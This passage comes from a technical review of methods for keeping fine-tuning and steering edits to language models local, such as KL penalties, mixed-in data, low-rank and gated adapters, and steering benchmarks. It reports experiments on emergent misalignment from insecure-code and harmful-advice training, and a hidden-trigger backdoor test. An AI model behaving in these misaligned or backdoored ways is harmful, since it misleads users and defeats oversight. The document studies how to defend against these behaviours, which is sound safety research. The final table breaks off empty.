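Kaczér and colleagues tested the form in which the penalty directly opposes the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets of 5,400 examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice (legal, medical and security). They asked the model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to these subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. To check whether the model had still learned the narrow behaviour, they scored its answers to 30 held-out questions from each dataset in the same way.

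With λ at 0.1, the penalty reduced general misalignment by 90 to 92% on all four datasets. It also weakened the intended effect, which here is in-domain misalignment, by 31 to 62%. The table shows both reductions for a range of λ.

| General / in-domain misalignment (%) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
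| λ = 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| λ = 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| λ = 1 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

General misalignment falls faster than in-domain misalignment as λ rises, so the penalty does more than slow all learning equally. On the code dataset, a λ of 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and kept 97% of the in-domain behaviour. No setting comes close to that result on the other three datasets. On the legal data, the same λ removed only 27% of the general misalignment, along with 14% of the in-domain behaviour. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers wouldn't know in advance which kind of dataset it had received.

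These figures probably underestimate the in-domain loss. The judge rated 44% of the model's answers to the security questions incoherent without the penalty and 3% with it, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. A model trained on good security advice gave almost no incoherent answers to the same questions, so the judge may have labeled much of the bad advice incoherent. If so, the penalty suppressed that bad advice too.

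The penalty clearly improves coherence on the general questions. Without it, fine-tuning made 11 to 23% of the answers incoherent. The penalty reduced this to 0.5 to 2.3%, close to the original model's 1.1%.

Most of these scores come from single runs. The main comparison gives 2.2% general misalignment for the legal dataset at a λ of 0.1, while the table above gives 3.0%, so differences of about a percentage point mean little. The pattern was the same on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, where the penalty removed 86 to 100% of the general misalignment and kept 24 to 59% of the in-domain behaviour.

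The kind of penalty matters too. Kaczér and colleagues also penalised the squared distance between the original and new activations at every fifth layer, which had almost no effect at any of the five strengths they tried. The strongest setting still left general misalignment at 20.2% on the medical data. In-domain behaviour hadn't fallen either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrict anything, and stronger settings might have worked.

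The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues call the defence fragile and cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which the misalignment became general after minimal further training without the penalty.

### Tasks that contradict the original model

Few people mind if a model learns less from a harmful dataset, so Kaczér and colleagues also tried to teach it harmless skills that the original model lacked.

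One was arithmetic with redefined symbols. In tier 0, the standard version, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. In tier 1, + and × swap meanings, so the same expression equals 8. Tiers 2 and 3 redefine more symbols.

| Correct answers (%) | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

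With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the new meanings, though it did better on standard arithmetic than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason follows from the calculation for single tokens. The original model gives 6 almost all the probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the new answer starts with a tiny probability. A penalty in the direction KL(new‖original) penalizes such answers heavily, and a worked solution needs several of them in a row.

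The penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Exact-match accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues consider this task more realistic than redefined arithmetic and leave open how often the penalty would hinder real customers. But the Faroese task also contradicts the original model less, since redefined arithmetic requires the model to reject answers it gave with high confidence. The answers to the Faroese questions are phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the model may mainly have had to learn to copy out the right one.

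The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for good answers instead of copying examples. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on school mathematics with three random seeds for each setting. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and to 78.3% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, it fell to 61.3%, below its level before training.

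### Mixing in ordinary data

Another way to use a reference set is to mix ordinary examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless questions and answers from WildGuardMix, a large collection of mostly synthetic conversations, and added 5% to each harmful dataset. They compared three sources of examples.

The simplest dataset was a random sample of questions and answers. Another version kept the sampled questions but replaced the answers with ones from the original model. Training on these answers is close to applying a KL penalty on a reference set. If the answers are randomly sampled from the original model, the average training loss on them equals KL(original‖new) plus the entropy of the original model's answers, which is constant.

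For the last version, they selected examples that a misaligned model would find unlikely. They scored each example by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the original) / loss under the original

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid extreme values. The misaligned models came from other harmful datasets, so the method didn't depend on having seen the dataset it was meant to guard against. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so they removed those.

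| General / in-domain misalignment (%) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty on training inputs, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 5% random data | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| 5% with the original model's answers | 0.8 / 54.1 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.6 / 17.3 |
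| 5% selected data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The selected data reduced general misalignment by 93 to 97% and kept at least 96% of the in-domain behaviour. Random data reduced general misalignment by 78 to 95% and kept at least 93% of the in-domain behaviour. These results strongly support protecting a separate set of inputs instead of the training inputs. The model also still learned redefined arithmetic with random data mixed in, scoring 28.5% on tier 1.

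The KL penalty kept the model much more coherent than mixing in selected data did. With the penalty, 0.5 to 2.3% of answers to the general questions were incoherent, compared with 11 to 15% with selected data. The rate without any protection was higher still. So although mixing in data removed most of the harmful answers, it left much of the other off-target change.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, a 5% share of selected data was less effective. It reduced general misalignment by 78 to 92% and kept 87 to 96% of the in-domain behaviour. Random data did better than selected data on the legal and security datasets, so the selection method doesn't always help. Raising the share of selected data to 50% reduced general misalignment to 0.4% on the medical dataset and 0.3% on the legal one, but required 50% more training.

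Computing a full KL penalty on the mixed-in examples would combine the two approaches, but Kaczér and colleagues didn't do this. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that such a penalty works better than next-token training on the same text, which suggests that the combination could restore coherence without suppressing the intended effect. This is a prediction, because that paper studied the loss of general abilities, not emergent misalignment.

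### Changes that nobody wants to undo

A KL penalty limits improvements as much as damage. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, testing 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of shutdown. In four models, ordinary fine-tuning changed scores on these behaviours by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and about as many changes were good as bad.

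They then added a KL penalty on the training inputs for two 3-billion-parameter models and compared 112 scores with those of the original models.

| Penalty weight | Average change (points) | Scores clearly changed | Scores clearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

"Clearly unchanged" means a statistical test put the difference within 5 points. Scores counted in neither column were too uncertain to classify. The largest penalty weight halved the average change, but Elcock and colleagues found that it also reduced beneficial changes. The average doesn't measure how much mathematics or programming the models still learned, so it covers only one side of the trade-off.

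Reinforcement learning on the same tasks changed the scores of the four models by only 1.5 points on average, with a KL weight of 0.005. A penalty that weak can't explain most of the difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. The more likely cause is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which already have a high probability, while ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate solutions that someone else wrote.

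### A separate budget for each example

If the penalty is harmful on some training examples and useful on others, its weight can vary between them. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a risk score s between 0 and 1, which they compute for each example or batch. The loss is

L = (1 − β) L_task + β KL(new‖original), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) s

Suppose β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9. An example with a risk of 0.05 has a β of 0.14, so the task loss counts about six times as much as the penalty. At a risk of 0.9, β is 0.82 and the penalty counts over four times as much as the task loss. The method works like a soft gate that operates only during training.

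The score comes from either a probe on the original model's activations at the end of the prompt or a language model that judges the answers. Goel and colleagues show that errors in the score can worsen the result by at most an amount proportional to the average error.

In one test, five chat models were fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' compliance with harmful requests to 96–97%. A method with a fixed constraint kept compliance to 4–14%, and the variable penalty kept it to 2–9%, so most of the protection didn't require varying the weight. Because all the training data was harmful, a method that prevented all learning would have done just as well, so this test can't show whether the intended effect survives.

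A test with a hidden trigger phrase is more informative, because half of its data was useful training that paired harmful requests with refusals. The other half paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, four of the five models gave harmful answers to 90 to 95% of requests with the trigger, compared with 21 to 46% under the fixed constraint and 4 to 18% under the variable penalty. But the variable penalty also prevented some of the useful learning. On requests without the trigger, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers 18.9% of the time before training, 2.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.7% with the variable penalty. The requests in both halves were harmful, so a high risk score could hold the model close to its original behaviour even where the training data would have made it safer.

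Another limit of the activation probe is that it uses only the prompt, not the training answer. It would therefore probably assign a low risk to the datasets Kaczér and colleagues used, in which people ask innocent questions and receive subtly harmful advice.

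## Does a low-rank or single-layer update stay local?

A low-rank update is limited to a few directions and a single-layer update to one layer of the model, but neither limit by itself confines the update to the intended inputs. Whether the update stays local depends on how it responds to each input.

### Steering with a strength set by the input

In a rank-one update, the change Δ is a column b times a row a. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write out its effect on an input x:

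(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

A rank-1 update baᵀ shifts the output along b, as a steering vector would, with a strength a·x that depends on the input x. The output shifts by b when a·x = 1, by −0.5b when a·x = −0.5, and not at all when x is perpendicular to a. A rank-8 update is the sum of eight such terms, so if inputs have 4,096 entries, it has no effect on inputs along 4,088 independent directions.

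Low-rank updates appear to have little effect on unrelated inputs. In *LoRAtorio*, Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025) argue this for image generators with adapters, which are small trained updates such as a LoRA. An adapter barely affects inputs that are roughly perpendicular to the directions it reads, and they expect many inputs unlike its training data to meet this condition.

A low-rank update mostly stays local if the other inputs are random. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the squared cosines between a vector and the perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical cosine is about 1/64. A rank-1 update aligned with the intended input therefore changes the output for a random input of the same length by only about 1.6% as much. A rank-8 update acts on a component with about 4.4% of a random input's length, and at rank 64 this rises to 12.5%.

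### Why unrelated text isn't perpendicular

Activations from real text on any topic share components. Suppose every activation has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along one common direction, and the rest is random. If a equals the intended activation, then a·x is 1 for that activation and about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for any other. Unrelated text therefore receives a quarter of the intended change, 16 times as much as in the calculation for random activations.

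Removing the common direction from a and rescaling the rest would bring the spill back down to about 1/64. But in ordinary fine-tuning, each training step changes a by a multiple of the current input, so a picks up whatever the training inputs share with other text. The loss penalizes the resulting spill only if the training data includes unrelated inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured this kind of overlap in Qwen 2.5 32B. They computed the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and again after fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The two directions had a cosine of 0.57, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in that model. When they whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in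 every direction, the cosine fell to 0.04. Most of the overlap therefore came from a few directions along which activations vary a lot in general, not from anything specific to the two datasets.

The image adapters that Foteinopoulou and colleagues tested were also less local than the theory implies. Each was trained on one character, style, object or background. With a prompt written for a different adapter, the output was closer to the original model's than with the adapter's own prompt, as expected, but the image's style still changed. The adapters also changed the model's predictions when there was no prompt, though generally less for backgrounds than for characters and styles.

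### Does training use the dependence on the input?

The factor a·x lets a low-rank update be selective, but training may leave this ability largely unused. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested this on image and video generators that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, for instance to write legible text in a picture or to please human judges. They froze each original model and added steering vectors to its layers that were the same for every prompt and token. They trained these vectors to imitate the improved model, without using the reward.

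The constant vectors recovered 90 to 96% of the improvement in six image models, and 90% and 112% in two video models. For seven of the eight models, Meral and colleagues also trained a LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors, which meant a rank of 1 or 2. They detected no difference between the LoRA and the vectors in six of these models. In the seventh, a video model, the LoRA recovered 70%, compared with 112% for the vectors.

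The side effects were just as general. One LoRA trained on human preferences reduced colour variation to 55% of the original model's, and the variety of pictures generated from an empty prompt to 85%. Constant vectors reduced them to 54% and 85%. So the LoRA changed the output even when the prompt was empty, and a constant shift was enough to reproduce this.

These rewards were meant to improve pictures for a wide range of prompts, so training did little to encourage a selective update. When models were instead taught the appearance of six fictional people from a few pictures, constant vectors recovered 68 to 83% of what the fine-tuned models had learned, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The LoRA's dependence on the input is therefore useful for some tasks, but the low-rank form of an update does not guarantee that the model's behavior on other inputs stays the same.

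### Small updates with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a small update with a broad effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one adapter in one layer.

Drake and Eberstadt found that a smaller update can spread further than a larger one. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRAs of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Each LoRA covered every linear layer, so even the rank-1 version made hundreds of rank-1 changes. For each rank, they collected 800 answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. A language model judged whether each answer was coherent and whether it was misaligned.

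| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers (%) | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers (%) | Insecure code (%) | Coherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

At rank 1, the model hardly learned to write insecure code, but a tenth of its answers were misaligned. At rank 64, it wrote insecure code more often, and broad misalignment nearly disappeared. When the same data was used for full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank, misalignment was about 0.3%, and it stayed near zero in four repeated runs.

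The overall misalignment rate falls partly because the models trained at higher ranks often answered with code, which can seldom show the kind of misalignment the questions test for. The share of prose answers dropped from about 80% at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64. Misalignment also fell among the prose answers, but the rank-64 figure is based on only about three misaligned answers.

A bigger weakness is that Drake and Eberstadt trained only once at each rank, and repeated runs can differ a lot. One repeat of their LoRA training on insecure code produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. The fall from rank 1 to rank 64 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the steps in between could be. The rise in insecure code is less certain, since ranks 1 and 32 have the same score.

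The pattern also appeared at only one model size. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1.

Several other results in the same study go against the idea that more rank means less spread:

- Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of that weight change, misalignment rose with the number they kept, up to nearly the full rate. Cutting down a finished update isn't the same as training at a low rank, but here the broad effect clearly needed many directions.
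- They cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o.
- Gemma 2 27B learned to write insecure code about twice as often as its control, 21% against 10%, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their main result to the limited capacity of a low-rank update. They argue that a rank-one update, unlike a full update, can't build a separate solution for insecure code, so training instead uses a direction the model already has. That direction separates misaligned from aligned answers and also makes insecure code somewhat more likely.

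Their measurements fit this account. The cosine between that direction and the average change in activations was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. Before training, a small step along the direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the reduction in loss isn't specific to insecure code.

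If the problem is the choice of direction, blocking one direction should help more than changing the rank. Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from the activations throughout a rank-32 training run, then restored it for testing. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The rates of insecure code were 8.0% and 10.4%, respectively. They did one run of each kind.

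The same idea backfired on the medical data. Pushing the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, while pushing along random directions left it unchanged or lower. The pattern held in three repeats. Training apparently compensated for the push, and the compensation remained after the push was removed.

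### How much rank does an edit need?

When facts are edited in a single matrix, the minimum rank of the update depends on how many independent changes the values need. Suppose ten facts have linearly independent keys. If every value needs the same change v, a rank-one update vwᵀ is enough, because some vector w has a dot product of 1 with all ten keys. If the values need ten linearly independent changes, the update must have rank at least ten, because its outputs can't span more dimensions than its rank.

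In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) measured how much rank fine-tuning needs in practice. They trained a model from scratch on invented facts so that they could check everything else it knew. The model had 31 million parameters, six layers and 256-dimensional activations. The facts covered 120,000 subjects, each with six attributes that could take one of 400 values, and the model recalled about 95% of them.

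They then fine-tuned the model to change one fact, ten facts to the same new value, or ten facts to ten different values. Rank 32 was enough for the first two cases, with little damage to other facts. Changing ten facts to different values required rank 64, and ranks above 64 reduced accuracy on everything else.

These results match the algebra on which task is harder, but the thresholds are far above the minimum ranks of one and ten. Iofinova and Alistarh tested no rank below 32, an eighth of the full dimension, so a lower rank might have been enough for the easier tasks. ROME, which makes a rank-one change in one layer, succeeded on about 95% of single edits. The number of training steps also matters, so a rank that seems too low may sometimes be enough with longer training.

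Iofinova and Alistarh also didn't rely on low rank alone to protect the model's other knowledge. For every two training examples with an edited fact, they included about five with facts that should stay the same, and they found these unchanged facts essential for preserving the rest of the model's knowledge. These extra examples are another form of the reference set.

A low rank was no longer an advantage when the task was large. Making the model forget an attribute, by training it to give the same value for every subject, reduced its accuracy on the other attributes to between 70 and 80%. The best results came from rank 128 and from full fine-tuning.

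### One layer or several?

Iofinova and Alistarh also tried every combination of the six layers, training only the attention matrices, only the feed-forward matrices, or both. With no limit on rank, training one kind of matrix in one layer was enough to change either one fact or ten. When changing a single fact, each additional layer tended to reduce accuracy on other facts, which supports updating only one layer. When changing ten facts, training more layers generally helped to preserve accuracy on the others.

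A higher rank can partly make up for updating fewer layers, and vice versa. At rank 32, an update usually had to cover several layers to succeed, while at rank 64 or above one layer could be enough. Limiting the rank and limiting the number of layers are therefore not independent safeguards, and tightening both may just make the edit fail.

An edit can also stay too local. In another version of the data, one attribute fully determined a second, so changing the first should have changed the second. ROME changed the first every time but the second only 90% of the time. In a third version, the facts had the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing where Mary works had practically no effect on the model's answer about where she lives. A specificity test would count that unchanged answer as a success, even though it is no longer consistent with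 the other facts.

These results come from a tiny model with artificial sentences, in which subjects, attributes and values never share a token. In a real language model, the same words appear in all three roles and facts overlap much more, so it is probably harder to keep an update from affecting related facts.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is stored?

An edit might leave other behaviours alone if the behaviour it targets is stored in one place and the edit is made there. Wang and Veitch show that a successful edit is very weak evidence that the behaviour is stored where the edit was made. People often choose a layer because an analysis suggests that the behaviour is stored there, and then treat a successful edit as confirmation.

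One study examined truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Following the earlier steering method ITI, the researchers trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers, then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding the usual steering vectors to these heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

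The steering vectors came from the same activations as the classifiers, so heads with poor classifiers probably also got poor vectors. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that truthfulness is stored in the chosen heads. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each site. To find it, Wang and Veitch trained rank-one updates to make truthful answers more likely than false ones, and restricted each update to act only through the chosen heads.

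With these better edits, updating the 16 selected heads worked about as well as updating all the heads. In many cases, updating 16 random heads did too. Updating just one head worked as well as updating all the heads for five of 24 randomly chosen heads. None of those five had an especially accurate classifier.

If five different heads can each control truthfulness, it makes little sense to say that truthfulness is stored in any one of them. Each head adds its output to an activation that all later layers read, so an edit made there to change one behaviour can also affect others, including those that depend on many other parts of the model.

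The selected heads did slightly better than random heads when scored on the model's probabilities for fixed true and false answers, rather than on what it wrote. The study covers only one behaviour, truthfulness, in one model, and single facts could be more localized.

Iofinova and Alistarh found a related problem with facts, where the best site to edit depended on the editing method as well as on the fact. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one fact into a run on another and checks where this restores the original answer. For the feed-forward matrices at the subject's name, patching pointed to the first layer, which was also the best place for ROME. But fine-tuning the last layers preserved other facts best.

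### Adapters that apply only to matching inputs

Low rank doesn't stop an update from affecting unintended inputs, so some editing methods add a gate. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each batch of edits its own small LoRA and switches it on only for inputs that resemble those edits.

While training each LoRA, MELO stores a vector for every edited prompt, taken from the activations at one layer. It groups nearby vectors that have the same answer into clusters, each with a centre c and a radius R. When a new prompt arrives, MELO computes its vector q and finds the nearest cluster. The weight change is then

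Δ = BA if the distance from q to c is at most R, and Δ = 0 otherwise

where BA is the LoRA of the closest stored edit in that cluster. Outside every cluster, the model is exactly the original, which is the same guarantee that CAST gives while its gate is shut.

With a larger cluster radius, each edit covers more paraphrases and there are fewer clusters to search. But if a new edit with a different answer falls too close to an existing cluster, MELO shrinks that cluster and deletes any stored edits that now fall outside it. Yu and colleagues found that larger radii caused more of these conflicts and so more forgotten edits.

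In a test on zsRE with a 60-million-parameter model, answers scored from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct one. An ordinary LoRA trained on one batch after another scored 0.26 on edited questions, 0.15 on paraphrases and 0.33 on unrelated questions. MELO scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.72 respectively.

Confinement here depends on the detector, and rank affects only how well the edit works once the detector fires. Raising the rank of each LoRA improved the edits but did not change the score on unrelated questions. Taking the stored vectors from the model's first layer, where they mostly capture surface wording, made that score much worse. The test was easy, however, because the unrelated questions came from a different collection and were unlikely to fall inside a cluster.

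GRACE and WISE also keep edits separate from the original weights. GRACE stores replacement activations, each with a key, and swaps one in when a prompt falls close enough to its key. WISE writes its edits to a second copy of part of the model, and a router selects which copy to use for each prompt.

Yang and colleagues included both methods among the baselines for FisherEdit and tested them on about 1,000 successive CounterFact edits. CounterFact is a harder test of confinement than the one used for MELO because it includes questions about neighbouring subjects.

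| After about 1,000 edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, Llama 3 8B | 21.8 | 26.2 | 78.1 |
| GRACE, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.2 | 41.9 | 64.6 |
| GRACE, Olmo 3 7B | 39.2 | 42.0 | 64.1 |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 61.6 |
| WISE, Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.2 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| WISE, Olmo 3 7B | 39.3 | 42.1 | 63.8 |

On Llama, GRACE had the highest specificity of the 13 methods compared and the lowest efficacy. It changed little on other inputs because few of its edits took effect. AlphaEdit's specificity was only 5 points lower, while its efficacy was 78 points higher. Yang and colleagues don't give scores for the unedited models, so it isn't clear how much of the original specificity GRACE preserved.

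The low efficacy is hard to explain by a strict detector alone, because the edited prompts should match their own stored keys almost perfectly. GRACE also scored higher on paraphrases than on the edited prompts, as unedited models do on CounterFact, which suggests that many of the stored edits never took effect. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GRACE scored 0.96 on edited questions, so it may have been poorly tuned for the larger models, and the later scores may be weak evidence of what a well-tuned memory could do.

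## Do confined interventions hold up under broader tests?

Most results so far come from tests chosen by a method's inventors, who often measure off-target change on inputs that resemble the reference set. Lee and colleagues did this when testing CAST, as did De Cao and colleagues when testing their KL constraint. Such tests can show that a method protects what its designers chose to protect, but they are weak evidence about anything else.

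### Protected and unprotected benchmarks

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how large this gap can be for ungated steering. Raj computed CAA vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using each vector both to increase and to reduce its behaviour gave 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting unchanged on new questions.

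With a budget of 1 point, 24 of the 56 cases had a usable strength. On new questions from the same three benchmarks, 23 of those 24 still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. A setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval was within the budget, so some failures at 1 point may be due to too few questions rather than real damage.

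The losses were larger on tests that Raj had not used to choose the settings. At the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Raj used only 64 maths problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who developed DSAS, and Fereidouni and colleagues, who developed GAPS, also chose steering strengths by limiting how much MMLU scores and perplexity worsened, so their methods could cause similar losses that those tests missed.

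Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the intended effect too. When Raj's models wrote free answers, a language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour. The sycophancy score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with steering against sycophancy and 2.77 with steering towards it. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards or against it.

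### What a fair comparison needs

Weaker steering also causes less off-target change, so a confined method should be compared with a weaker version of the unconfined one. Suppose a constant refusal vector raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on harmful prompts and 20 on harmless ones, while a gated version raises it by 30 and 8. If the constant vector at lower strength raises it by 30 and 5, the gate is worse than reducing the strength, even though it cuts the increase on harmless prompts from 20 points to 8. A fair test therefore compares methods at the same intended effect, or plots off-target change against intended effect across a range of strengths.

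The test inputs should cover many behaviours and should not have been used to build the method or choose its settings. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If steering raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the average change is zero, but the root mean square change, which ignores the sign, is 10. The average is useful for checking whether the model got worse overall, while the root mean square is better for checking whether other behaviours stayed as they were.

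Control vectors can show whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Raj used three kinds:

- random vectors of the same length as the steering vector;
- vectors computed from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer in a pair counted as the desired one;
- random vectors scaled to cause the same off-target KL divergence, within 10%, on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

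The third control is the strictest, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vectors raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three kinds of control had almost no effect. The intended effect therefore came from the learned direction rather than from general disruption.

A confinement method needs its own control. A gate could be compared with a random gate that opens equally often, and a projection with one that removes the same number of random directions. Eshraghi and colleagues came close to the random-gate control when they compared gates that steered the same share of tokens. Drake and Eberstadt used a version of the random-direction control when they blocked a random direction, as well as the misalignment direction, during fine-tuning.

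### Gates against other ways of limiting steering

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of two kinds of confinement across many behaviours. It tested five steering methods on three chat models, with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behaviour, moral judgement and reasoning. The researchers steered the models to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured off-target change as the root mean square across all the other areas.

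They compared three set-ups. The first discarded any combination of layer and strength whose KL divergence from the original model averaged more than 0.1 on Alpaca prompts. The second dropped this filter and used the combination with the largest intended effect. The third also had no filter but used a CAST gate. The filter limits the same quantity as a KL training penalty, but it applies when choosing a vector, not during training.

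Removing the filter strengthened the intended effect on refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled the off-target change. With the gate, the intended effect on refusal was as large as without the filter, and the off-target change was close to the level with the filter. For hallucination, the gated set-up usually had the largest intended effect and only slightly more off-target change. It did worse on bias because, Siu and colleagues explain, the bias prompts resembled the Alpaca prompts used to calibrate the gate, so the gate opened too often.

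The gate also failed in one of the hallucination tests. Even with the gate, steering Llama 3.1 8B to stay faithful to the text in its prompt led it to answer some harmful requests and made it much more biased and worse at moral judgements. A shut gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on those unrelated test prompts.

A KL limit on ordinary instructions can miss off-target changes. With the filter, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points, but social behaviour and moral and political judgements changed by more than 10 points on Llama and by about 5 on the other two models. Most developers of confined methods rely on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, which were the least sensitive to off-target change. Raj's larger losses in mathematics came from problems with written solutions, whereas the main reasoning tests here were multiple-choice.

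In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, a set of tests covering 23 methods. Some of these are confined, but none uses a CAST gate, null-space projection or KL penalty. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answers, and the tests used up to 500 concepts. One of the gated methods, A-PSR, adds a learned vector at every layer, with a strength that depends on each token's activation. S-PSR does the same at one layer. The tests also covered a rank-4 LoRA in four layers.

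Prompting, the baseline, put a short instruction about the concept before each question. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. The comparison with prompting hardly depends on how much weight each side effect gets. With a million random weightings, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% on both models, and in 89 to 92% when a few measures received most of the weight.

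The table shows the 2-billion-parameter model's results on English questions, followed by its average results across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All three scores range from 0 to 2. DiffMean is a plain steering vector.

| English → other languages | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
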